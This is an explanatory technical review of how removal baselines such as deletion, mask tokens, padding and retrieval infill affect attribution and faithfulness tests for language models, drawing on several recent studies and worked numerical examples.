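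An experiment by Hase and colleagues gives indirect support. They searched at random for small sets of words that preserve a model's confidence when everything else is hidden. The task was SNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For ordinary BERT models, the search found sets that gave 1.5 points more confidence than the full text (a sufficiency of −1.5). For BERT models also trained on altered inputs, the best sets it found gave 15.4 points less. The researchers explain that it is easier to find words that push a model's confidence to an extreme when the inputs are out of distribution.

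The fourth premise is probably too strong for pretrained models. BERT's response to a mask token also reflects the billions of words it was pretrained on, so it isn't simply due to chance. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that networks vary with their random seed even on ordinary inputs, but they don't measure how much of an attribution the seed explains. An auditor who can retrain the model could test the premise by training several copies with different seeds. If the copies agree on the original texts but disagree on the altered ones, the premise holds for that model.

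Plenty of text on the web has words missing, and deployed models receive such text when users leave out words or organisations redact names before sharing a document. An audit can therefore reasonably treat a model's response to deleted words as a real part of its behaviour, whatever caused the response. This reasoning does not apply to zero vectors, which no typed text can produce, or to reviews that are four-fifths mask tokens.

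Even for realistic gaps, the objection applies only to some conclusions. If the auditor wants to know how a hiring model scores CVs with the names redacted, a redacted CV is the right input. If the question is whether the name affected the score of a complete CV, the redacted CV's score combines the effect of the name with the effect of the redaction itself. The argument of Hase and colleagues applies to the second question. It doesn't require the attribution to be false, because an attribution can correctly describe what one trained model does and still mislead a reader who takes it as a sign of what the model learned.

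### Measuring strangeness by accuracy

Hase and colleagues also ran an early comparison of removal methods. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with ten random seeds for each combination. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so Hase and colleagues attributed differences in accuracy to how far out of distribution each method's inputs were.

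The five methods were hiding tokens from attention, replacing them with the mask token, deleting them, replacing them with the zero vector, and averaging over words sampled from a language model. The mask token and hiding tokens from attention did best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2 for BERT, and by up to 5.48 on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than hiding tokens from attention for RoBERTa. The gaps almost disappeared when Hase and colleagues also trained models on altered inputs, so the gaps came largely from what the models had trained on.

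Accuracy is a weak measure, as the result for sampled words shows. Sampled words make the most natural text of the five methods, yet their accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below the best method's. A likely reason is that a natural replacement can change the right answer. If the sampler replaces "awful" with "wonderful" in "The film was awful", a good classifier will predict "positive", and the test will count this as an error. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the altered input is strange or that it is normal text with a different meaning. Accuracy also does not capture changes in scores that leave the predicted label the same, although attributions depend on them.

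### Measuring strangeness by likelihood and internal activity

The 2021 ranking covers two masked language models with ordinary fine-tuning, and later work shows that it doesn't hold for all models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) tested two kinds of Gemma-2b, a small autoregressive model from Google: an instruction-following version and a version fine-tuned for each classification task.

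Their measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. For each version, they calculated it on 200 original texts and set a threshold at the 99th percentile, so about 1 per cent of normal texts count as out of distribution. They chose it because removal mostly changes the style of a text (*background shift*), which likelihood tends to detect well. It is less suited to *semantic shift*, where the content belongs to a class that was not in the training data.

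The experiment removed the 10 to 50 per cent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and was repeated for six methods. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of SST-2 texts over the threshold across those methods. For the last row, a second language model filled the gaps left by the removed tokens.

| Removal method | Instruction-following version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
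| Deletion | 19.9–83.8 | 0.3–2.3 |
| Unknown token | 97.3–100 | 0.6–3.4 |
| Mask token | 93.3–99.5 | 0.0–0.5 |
| Hiding from attention | 62.6–80.9 | 0.0–0.1 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.7–10.9 | 0.4–2.4 |

For the instruction-following version, the mask token was among the worst choices, and deletion was often much milder. An auditor of such a model therefore can't rely on the 2021 advice to use the mask token or hide words from attention. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models, measures and rules for choosing the tokens.

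The range for deletion is wide because the result depends on which words are deleted. About 20 per cent of the shortened texts exceeded the threshold when the words were chosen by gradient size, compared with 81 per cent when they were chosen by KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values. A faithfulness test that compares these two methods by deletion therefore gives the model far more inputs above the threshold for KernelSHAP, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

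The fine-tuned version's low figures have two possible explanations. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to damaged text. But they also cite research showing that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect unusual style. The model's likelihoods may no longer distinguish normal text from damaged text, even though its fine-tuning data contained no such damage. If so, a low percentage is weak evidence that the model's scores for altered inputs are reliable.

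Likelihood has other limits as an audit tool. Auditors have to divide it by the length of the text, or deletion will look better because shorter texts have fewer terms to add up. Likelihood also can't detect a fluent sentence whose meaning has changed, such as "The film was dull".

Madsen and colleagues apply a statistical test that Matan and colleagues developed for images to RoBERTa's internal values. They first record the distribution of these values on validation texts. For each altered input, they calculate how unusual its internal values are compared with that record, and combine the results into one p-value. A low p-value is evidence that the input is out of distribution.

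Masked inputs consistently passed only when the model's fine-tuning had included masked texts. For those models, Madsen and colleagues also masked the validation texts at random, so a pass means a text masked according to an explanation resembles a randomly masked text, not necessarily a complete one. As they note, no test can prove that an input is in distribution, since a high p-value only means the test found no difference.

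An out-of-distribution input doesn't always change an audit's conclusion. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that its new attribution methods stayed ahead of older ones on Llama and Qwen when padding tokens replaced zero vectors. Neither replacement is natural text, so the result doesn't show whether natural replacements would give the same ranking.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for image models in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided photographs into small squares, blacked out more and more of them, and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As more squares turned black, the network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whatever the photograph showed. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first.

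Balasubramanian and Feizi found that removing random squares harmed ResNet-50 more than removing the most important regions first. If the harm came from lost information, removing the most important regions first would have done more harm. They explain that scattered squares look like a maze, while the most important regions tend to be next to each other.

The bias also made attributions unreliable. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different baseline colours, and the top-ranked squares for different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen squares would. When they tested the explanations by blacking out the squares LIME ranked highest, the model's predictions changed about as fast as when they followed a random ranking. An image transformer largely avoided these problems when they dropped the squares from its input instead of colouring them.

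They measured the bias in three ways: the share of predictions that stay the same, how closely a changed prediction is related in meaning to the original one, and the entropy of the predicted classes, which falls when predictions crowd into a few classes. Sridhar and colleagues express the shift as a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of class frequencies:

$$\text{missingness bias} = \sum_c p'(c)\,\ln\frac{p'(c)}{p(c)}$$

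Here $p(c)$ is the share of original inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $p'(c)$ is the same share for altered inputs. They credit the measure to Jain and colleagues and to Balasubramanian and Feizi, although Jain and colleagues reported entropy rather than KL divergence. If the model predicts all classes equally often on the original inputs, the KL divergence equals the drop in entropy from the original to the altered inputs.

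Suppose a classifier labels 500 of 1,000 reviews positive and 500 negative. After the auditor masks half the words in each, it labels 200 positive and 800 negative. The missingness bias is

$$0.2\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} + 0.8\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} = -0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193$$

If the frequencies had stayed at 500 and 500, the result would have been zero. It would also be zero if 200 reviews switched from positive to negative and another 200 switched the other way, even though 400 predictions would have changed. The share of unchanged predictions would reveal this. Neither measure detects a score that falls from 0.95 to 0.55, because the predicted class is still "positive", yet such a fall would give the removed word an attribution of 0.40.

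The measure can also count lost information as bias. If a filter flags 200 of 1,000 comments as toxic, and only 80 after the auditor removes half the words, the KL divergence is 0.055. But the filter may be working correctly, since many of the comments no longer contain an insult. When one label depends on the presence of certain words, an auditor needs a further check, such as removing only words that people judge irrelevant and seeing whether the label frequencies still shift.

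Multiple-choice questions suit the measure better because, if the right answer is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, removing words from the question gives a model no reason to favour one letter. Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, replacing words with a meaningless string. Even after fine-tuning the model on altered questions, they measured a bias of 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other.

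Missing data can also bias models that have built-in support for it. XGBoost, a method for tabular data that accepts empty cells, showed more bias on two medical datasets when Sridhar and colleagues left cells empty than when they filled them with averages.

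## Deleted words, mask tokens and padding in models that predict the next token

Llama, Qwen and most other large language models in current use are autoregressive. Yet researchers designed most attribution methods for encoder models, the family that includes BERT, as Pramanik and Bastian (2026) note in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Removing a word is harder in an autoregressive model because of how the model learns. Training minimises

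$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ of a training text with $N$ tokens, $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. Every position holds a real token, so the model gets no practice at predicting from a text in which some word is unknown.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes that removing words gives a valid attribution only if training included inputs altered in the same way. For an ordinary autoregressive model, deleting words comes closer to meeting this condition than replacing them with a zero vector or visible padding, because training text from the web sometimes has words missing.

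### Special tokens as stand-ins for a word

Most vocabularies include tokens that rarely or never occur in the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024) searched a wide range of models for such tokens and report in *Fishing for Magikarp* that they often include padding, unknown-word and reserved tokens. The embedding of such a token depends on whether the model uses separate input and output vector tables.

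Llama 2 has separate tables for input and output vectors. Apart from weight decay, which routinely shrinks the model's weights, a token's input vector therefore changes only when the token occurs in a training text. The input vector of an unused token stays at its small starting value or drifts towards zero.

A near-zero vector can act very differently from a zero vector. Before the first attention layer, Llama and Qwen divide each token's vector by $\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2)+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This leaves a zero vector unchanged, but if every entry of a padding vector is 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, the rescaled entries are 0.995, as large as those of an ordinary word.

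Gemma uses the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token, so every training step adjusts every vector in it. The vectors of tokens that are never the correct next token all move in a similar direction. *To See the Unseen* (2026) examined the 99 deliberately unused tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144. In all four model sizes, their vectors were more alike than those of 100 randomly chosen used tokens. In a fine-tuning experiment on symbolic reasoning, the model reached about 90 per cent accuracy within 500 steps when adjectives or letters served as symbols, but needed about 5,000 steps with unused tokens. An unused Gemma token is therefore a poor blank, because training has changed its vector without ever using it as an input.

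Land and Bartolo found that many mask tokens in models that predict the next token appeared to have occurred in training, although they had expected these tokens to be completely untrained. The likely cause is code and guides about language models that contain the mask string as ordinary text. An instruction-following model given "The film was [MASK] good" might therefore continue as if the text were a fill-in-the-blank exercise. If the vocabulary has no mask token, the tokenizer splits the mask string into several ordinary tokens, which makes the text longer.

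A model may not have a separate token for padding. According to *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* (SemanticDiff), a change to Hugging Face's Transformers library, Qwen3 uses token 151643 both for padding and to mark the start or end of a text. An auditor who fills a gap in a Qwen3 prompt with padding may therefore be inserting a text boundary.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's response fixed and replaces the prompt words under study with end-of-sequence tokens at the same positions. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those words. In training, an end-of-sequence token marks where a text or a reply stops, so the comparison prompt appears to end many times.

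Their faithfulness test also inserts end-of-sequence tokens, which may favour their method over rivals that remove words differently. But their method also did better than FlashTrace, an earlier method, on a measure that doesn't involve removing words. When Qwen3-8B had to retrieve facts hidden among distractors, their method's top-ranked tokens included 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text. The end-of-sequence baseline can therefore help locate evidence, but the size or sign of each score might change with a different baseline.

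When a tokenizer has no mask token, SHAP inserts an ellipsis, which is at least common in training text. But an ellipsis can mark a pause, a trailing-off or a cut in a quotation, so "The film was ... good" can sound like hesitant praise.

### Deletion and hiding from attention

In an autoregressive model, the computation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Removing a word therefore changes the computation for everything after it but not for earlier words. Unlike a masked language model, an autoregressive model can't use later words at the mask token itself, so it can only use them to compensate for the missing word at later positions.

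Deleting a word also moves the later words up, and the effect depends on how the model encodes position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so every later word gets a different vector. Llama and Qwen instead encode the distance between two tokens, so distances among the later words stay the same and only distances across the gap shrink. The shift matters little when one word is deleted from a long prompt, but a sufficiency test that deletes nine tenths of the text puts words side by side that were originally far apart.

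In a network of ordinary attention layers, hiding a token from attention differs from deleting it only in the position numbers of the later tokens, because those tokens receive no information from a hidden token. If the software renumbers the visible tokens, the two methods are identical. An auditor who reports them as two independent checks should make sure that they differ.

Hiding a token is more complicated in newer designs. Liang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B, in which some layers keep a running memory that each token updates and later tokens use. An attention mask alone doesn't stop a token from entering that memory, so the software has to block the update separately.

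Deleting a word can also leave a stray space, which can change the tokens around the gap because autoregressive tokenizers often attach a space to the word after it. Captum's *Interpretable Input* page gives the empty string as the default baseline for pieces of text in a template. Its example fills the template "{} feels {} right now" with "He" and "depressed". Under the default, removing "depressed" leaves two spaces in a row, and removing "He" leaves a space at the start.

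### Empty messages in a chat template

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed template, with special tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The template is easy to break. *Tokenization Gotchas* compares two software tools' tokens for the same Llama 2 conversation and finds that one tool added a space after the opening marker. Auditors therefore usually leave the template unchanged. For example, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests faithfulness in models that process images and text by replacing question tokens with padding, but it excludes the template's tokens.

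A Shapley value requires the model's score with every word removed. If the auditor keeps a chat model's template intact, that score comes from an odd input, a correctly formatted user turn with nothing in it. If the prompt contains a review and a question about it, and the auditor removes only the review, the sensible reply is to ask for the review.

In an invented example, the question is whether a review is positive or negative, and the score is the probability of the next token:

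| | "Positive" | "Negative" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review included | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Review removed | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Measured by the raw probability of "Positive", the review contributes 0.09 − 0.06 = +0.03. If the auditor rescales the probabilities of the two labels to sum to one, the review contributes 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. The raw contribution is positive, even though the review is negative, because the model gives little probability to either label without the review. A classifier with a dedicated output layer doesn't have this problem, since its probabilities cover only the labels.

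Where the filler goes also matters, because an autoregressive model generates its answer from the last position in the prompt. A reply in *MedGemma finetuning*, a thread on Google's developer forum, explains that padding has to go on the left during generation because training doesn't teach the model to continue from padding tokens. If a prompt has no template and an auditor replaces its last word with padding, the model has to start its answer from that padding.

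### Ten models with visible padding

Software normally hides padding from a model, even during training. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a coding error makes it visible. A programmer using the Transformers library can easily make such an error by leaving out the attention mask, which causes the model to process padding like any other token.

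The study simulates this error and is not an attribution audit, but it helps judge padding baselines because the researchers put padding in front of complete prompts. No information was missing, so the added tokens alone caused the changes they measured.

They tested ten instruction-following models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and added 0 to 128 padding tokens. They then compared each model's activations with and without padding, layer by layer, on 128 prompts. The similarity fell most in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in Qwen-1.8B and in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

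One test of padding measured text quality by comparing answers to 128 TruthfulQA questions with reference answers, using shared words and similarity of meaning. Both measures dropped sharply in the two Llama 2 models and Qwen-1.8B with four or more padding tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen-7B also had severe drops. The Gemma models kept their quality at every amount of padding, and some of their scores rose. When asked whether it was human, the smaller Llama 2 model answered sensibly with up to four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight, and produced digits and stray words with 16.

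The test for social bias was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. When a question's context is ambiguous, the right answer is that one can't tell; otherwise the context gives the answer. A higher bias score means the model's answers fit stereotypes more often.

The published bias scores are for Llama-3.1-8B. Its age bias fell in both kinds of context as padding increased, but its physical-appearance bias in ambiguous contexts rose with up to 16 padding tokens and then fell. Because the effect of padding depends on the category and the number of tokens, an auditor can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

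One ambiguous question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The recorded answer changed repeatedly:

| Padding tokens | Answer of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| 0 | The grandfather |
| 1 or 2 | Can't be determined |
| 4 or 8 | The grandfather |
| 16 | The grandson |
| 32 or 64 | The grandfather |
| 128 | Can't be determined |

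Large amounts of padding also weakened refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B, even though its text quality did not collapse as other models' did. Fluent answers therefore do not guarantee that visible padding has left the scores unchanged.

The study doesn't compare padding with other meaningless tokens, so the effects may not be specific to padding. It also puts the padding at the front of the text, whereas an attribution audit replaces particular words in the middle with padding, and the effect there could be larger or smaller.

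The results undermine the assumption that visible padding is neutral. When visible padding replaces a word, the word's score combines the effect of removing the word with the effect of adding padding, which can raise or lower the score. The padding effect may also vary with the number of tokens in the word. If one name is a single token and another is four, replacing them inserts different amounts of padding, and their scores could differ even if the model treats the names alike. An auditor can get a rough idea of the problem by adding the same number of visible padding tokens to the intact prompt. These results don't apply if the auditor hides the padding from the model.

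### When the output stays the same

Padding can change an answer even when no information is missing. A model can also lose words it would normally use and still give the same answer. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this in two settings.

In the simpler experiment, they trained small transformers to continue number sequences, then tested them on sequences with some numbers replaced by zeros. The larger model still predicted the next number correctly in about 95 per cent of cases with a tenth of the numbers replaced, 67 per cent with three tenths, and 23 per cent with half. Because the model had trained only on undamaged sequences, its tolerance for damaged ones was a by-product of learning to predict.

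The other setting used five instruction-following models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. The models had to answer science and common-sense questions and find an answer in a passage. Garg and Beck deleted words, replaced them with function words such as "the" and "of", scrambled their spelling, or added irrelevant sentences. Accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased, and deletion and replacement reduced it most.

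One science question is about which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands. With half its content deleted, it reads "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" The answer options, including the correct "dry palms", stay intact. A model that answers correctly may have reconstructed the question or picked the most likely option from general knowledge. Garg and Beck acknowledge that stored knowledge can contribute in pretrained models, so the number sequences give clearer evidence that models restore missing content from context.

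To find out where the repair happens, the researchers ran a model on damaged input and replaced its internal activations at selected positions with those from the undamaged run. In the first layer of the larger number model, swapping at a damaged position changed the right answer's score about 20 times as much as swapping at an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, intact positions had the larger effect, and in the last layers nearly all of the effect came from the final position. The pretrained models followed the same broad pattern, but the researchers could test them only on replaced or misspelled words, because deletion changes the number of tokens and the two runs no longer line up.

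Simple classifiers trained on the pretrained models' activations could also distinguish damaged from undamaged prompts almost perfectly from the earliest layers. So a model can give the usual answer while its internal state clearly differs from normal. The model may not use this difference, though, since a classifier can pick up information that doesn't affect the output.

A more general objection to removal tests is that a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue this in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on the explanations that models write for their own answers. Their example is a model that still predicts a sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses one. The example is weak support for the objection, because a prompt that demands "positive" or "negative" will get one or the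 other. The label's probability may still have fallen, for example from 0.95 to 0.60, and an audit that uses probabilities would detect the drop.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that an unchanged prediction can count against an explanation. This is fair if the explanation is that the answer depended on the removed words, but less fair if it is only that the model used them, because the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

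Shapley values can give a phrase credit even when another phrase in the prompt would be enough to produce the same answer. Suppose a model can identify a city from either of two phrases, so the score is 0.90 with one or both phrases and 0.10 with neither. Occlusion gives each phrase zero, while the Shapley value of each is 0.40. But Shapley values don't help when the model can answer from memory. Suppose a prompt asks who wrote *Hamlet* and includes a passage naming Shakespeare, and the model gives "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.95 with or without any part of the passage. Every word of the passage then scores zero, because removing words from the prompt, by any method, doesn't remove what the model has memorised.

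The auditor could change the passage to name Marlowe instead. If the answer changes to Marlowe, the model can use the passage when it conflicts with memory. This would not show whether the model used the original passage, which agreed with memory.

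## Verdicts on whether explanations are faithful and agree with one another

An unchanged output doesn't settle whether the model used the removed words, so auditors look for further support before they trust an explanation. They often look for "consistency", a word that covers three separate claims:

| Claim | Example | Where the baseline enters |
|---|---|---|
| One explanation passes a faithfulness test under several removal methods | Keeping only "gorgeous" preserves the score, whether the test deletes the other words or replaces them | In the test |
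| Two attribution methods agree | LIME and integrated gradients both rank "gorgeous" first | In both methods, often as two different baselines |
| A model's stated reasons match its attributions | The model says "gorgeous" decided the matter, and "gorgeous" has the highest Shapley value | In the attributions, although the stated reasons involve no removal |

None of these claims implies the others. Two attribution methods can agree that a word is important even though it does not affect the model's output, for example because both methods replace words with the same misleading token.

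*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness relative to a chosen family of alterations, such as masking. The model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way, and the attribution must predict the effects of those alterations within a set tolerance. An explanation can therefore be faithful under deletion but unfaithful under masking.

### Testing an explanation against random words

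Removing almost any part of a text tends to lower the model's score, so a large drop does not show that an explanation contains the right words. In *ICE* (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), Basu and Chakraborty (2026) add a control by checking whether the explanation does better than randomly chosen words.

The test keeps the 20 per cent of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, removes the rest, and calculates how much of the score survives:

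$$\text{retention}(r) = \frac{f(x_r) - f(\emptyset)}{f(x) - f(\emptyset)}$$

Here $x_r$ is the altered input that keeps the top tokens $r$, and $f(\emptyset)$ is the score of an empty input. For an instruction-following model, the empty input is the usual prompt with nothing in the text field. A retention of 1 means the top tokens preserve the whole score, and 0 means they add nothing to the score of the empty input.

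The test then draws 50 random sets with the same number of tokens and calculates the retention of each. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60 per cent, weakly faithful at 55 to 60, near-random at 50 to 55 and anti-faithful below that. They treat 55 per cent as the threshold for positive evidence.

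They run the test with two removal methods, deletion and *retrieval infill*. Retrieval infill replaces each removed token with one drawn from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out a list of tokens that indicate a label. This keeps the text's length. It is a form of interventional sampling because it ignores the words that remain.

In one example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for "positive" and the empty input at 0.50. Attention ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest.

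| | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Altered input | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate | 92% | 68% |

Retention halves under infill, but the win rate falls by only about a quarter because the random sets also lose some of their score. Basu and Chakraborty label the first result "faithful" and the second "weakly faithful". But 68 per cent is above their cutoff of 60, so by their bands both results count as faithful.

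The win rate compares retention values only with one another, so the score of the empty input usually cancels out. It doesn't when a text gives the label a lower score than the empty input does. The denominator is then negative, so the formula gives a lower retention to a word set with a higher score.

Fifty random sets give only weak evidence about a single text. The p-value is one plus the number of random sets that match or beat the explanation, divided by 51. If there are no ties, the example's p-value is 5/51 = 0.10 under deletion and 17/51 = 0.33 under infill. The lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so after a correction for testing 500 texts at the 10 per cent level, no explanation can count as significant unless at least 99 do. The main results are therefore win rates averaged over many texts.

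### How often the removal method changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven autoregressive models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5, Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2. The four English tasks were classifying the sentiment of single sentences (SST-2) and of long film reviews (IMDB), classifying news by topic (AG News), and judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). They used 500 texts per task and computed attributions from attention weights and from gradients.

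With attention, switching from deletion to infill moved the win rate across the 55 per cent threshold in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Deletion (%) | Retrieval infill (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1, IMDB | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek, SST-2 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 |
| LFM2, AG News | 57.0 | 51.1 |

A threshold of 50 per cent would give three reversals, and one of 60 per cent would give six. On texts in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, the published win rates cross the 55 per cent threshold in 9 of 39 comparisons, a slightly higher share than in English.

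The 44-point fall for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI is unusual. On the same task, Qwen scored 77.3 per cent under deletion and 77.5 under infill. Across the 21 combinations with short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in two thirds, with a median advantage of 1.7 points and a mean of 4.6. Without that Llama-3.2 result, the mean would be 2.7. Gains and losses partly cancel in these averages, but even ignoring direction, the median gap is only 2.4 points.

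The four gaps above 10 points all come from the two Llama models. An auditor therefore can't use the average gap as a margin of error for a new model. That margin would have been wider than necessary for Qwen on e-SNLI and too narrow to be useful for Llama-3.2.

Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. The published 95 per cent intervals extend roughly two to six points either side of a win rate, so LFM2's drop of 5.9 points is weak evidence that the removal method mattered for that model.

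On the long IMDB reviews, infill gave a higher win rate than deletion for four of the seven models. For Llama-3.2, the win rate was 71.3 per cent with deletion and 91.8 per cent with infill. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four fifths of a long review badly damages the text, while infill preserves its length. Neither method is therefore the cautious choice for every text.

Other settings can change a verdict at least as much as the choice between deletion and infill. GPT-2's attention win rate ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent across five wordings of the SST-2 prompt, compared with a gap of 8.2 points between deletion and infill in the main experiment. On German texts, the win rate rose from 47.2 per cent when the test kept a tenth of the tokens to 66.6 per cent when it kept half.

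Mask tokens and padding had a larger effect than infill. On 100 SST-2 texts, GPT-2's attention win rate was 59.8 per cent with deletion, 12.9 with the unknown token and 13.4 with padding. Basu and Chakraborty leave the last two methods out of their main tests because they produce degenerate outputs in autoregressive models. Erratic outputs alone would not explain such low win rates, since the explanation should still win about half the time. Either the model responds to these inputs systematically, or many scores are tied, and the test counts ties as losses for the explanation.

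### Explanations that do worse than chance

Under deletion, explanations also kept less of the score than the random sets of words did in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the top rank to a function word at the start of the sentence. The lowest English figure was 29.5 per cent, for GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI. But half of the 18 were between 45 and 50 per cent, where the difference from chance could easily be sampling error.

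DeYoung and colleagues' definition of comprehensiveness in ERASER includes no such control. Basu and Chakraborty compared ERASER-style scores with win rates in 120 cases, covering ten large models, six tasks and two measures. They removed steps in a model's written reasoning rather than words in its input. They counted a verdict as positive if the score was at least 0.5 for the ERASER-style measure, or at least 55 per cent for the win rate.

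The two verdicts differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of those only the ERASER-style score was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19 per cent. Removing either the chosen steps or random steps badly damaged the answer.

The comparison supports using a random control, but the rate of disagreement depends on the cutoff of 0.5, which ERASER does not prescribe. Ties may also have lowered the win rates. If removing any set of steps nearly always changes the answer, the explanation and the random sets will often tie. The results for reasoning steps may not apply to words. On 50 arithmetic problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.13 for tokens and 0.80 for steps on a test of whether the chosen parts were necessary.

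A random control is fair only if it keeps as many words as the explanation does. Huang and Chan examined an earlier pair of measures that keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and replace the others with zero vectors. Methods with higher average scores therefore keep more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients kept about 18. The random scores got the better sufficiency result (0.132 against 0.089; higher is better).

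Once Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected number of words, random scores came last on sufficiency, on average, for both Llama and Mistral. But the attribution methods did better than random only when the test kept more than half of the words. ICE keeps a fifth, so some of its near-random results may reflect how little text the model received.

### Does agreement between removal methods make a verdict sound?

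Basu and Chakraborty recommend testing each explanation with at least two removal methods. They treat the evidence as strong when the results agree, and treat any gap between the results as a measure of uncertainty. Unlike F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model on altered inputs, they leave the model unchanged, so their verdicts describe the model people use.

They checked the rule on cases where they thought they knew the right verdict. In four SST-2 sentences, Llama-3.1's gradients ranked a word such as "a" highest and ignored adjectives such as "gorgeous". Both removal methods gave these explanations a win rate of zero. As positive cases, they chose two combinations they call genuinely faithful: Llama-3.1's gradients on e-SNLI (97.2 and 90.1 per cent) and Qwen's attention on IMDB (94.9 and 96.3 per cent).

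This support is weak. The positive cases are called faithful because of their high win rates, so no independent evidence supports them. The negative cases rest on a human judgement that "a" cannot matter to the model. But when Basu and Chakraborty compared explanations with evidence that people had marked in e-SNLI, the overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 for each of three models). Human judgement may be more reliable in cases as clear as "a" against "gorgeous", but four sentences from one model are too few to establish a general rule.

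The random sets protect against one error that removal methods can share. If removal pushes every altered text towards "negative" by the same amount, it affects the explanation and the random sets equally, so the win rate stays the same.

Comparisons with random sets of words don't protect against a model that behaves differently when little text is left. Suppose a classifier classifies complete reviews by the director's name but falls back on adjectives when there is no name. An explanation that wrongly lists "gorgeous" and "seductive" would beat most random sets, whether the other words were deleted or infilled. Both tests would show only that the adjectives can produce the verdict, although the classifier used the name to classify the complete review.

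Deletion and infill are also less independent than they seem. The infilled text "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive", which deletion produces, although Basu and Chakraborty present infill as an in-distribution alternative. If a model has trained on neither kind of text, agreement between deletion and infill may only mean that the model reacts to both kinds of broken sentence in the same way.

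The replacement words can also carry information. The filter blocks 49 tokens for SST-2, which can hardly cover every word that film critics use to praise or complain. It blocks none for AG News, and 18 topic words get through. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that at most 0.2 per cent of texts receive a token that should have been on the list. Their estimate assumes four draws from a vocabulary of 50,000, but infill replaces four fifths of a text, which can be about 400 tokens in a long review, and it draws them from real texts, where topic words are common.

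Of the 490 infilled texts they checked, 3.7 per cent (about 18) contained such a token. The win rate for these texts differed by 3 points from the rest, which was not statistically significant, but with so few texts the check could have missed a sizeable effect.

Disagreement between removal methods is more informative than agreement. A gap of 44 points between deletion and infill means that at least one of the two verdicts depends on how the test removed words, but identical scores could still reflect an error that both methods share.

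### When attribution methods disagree

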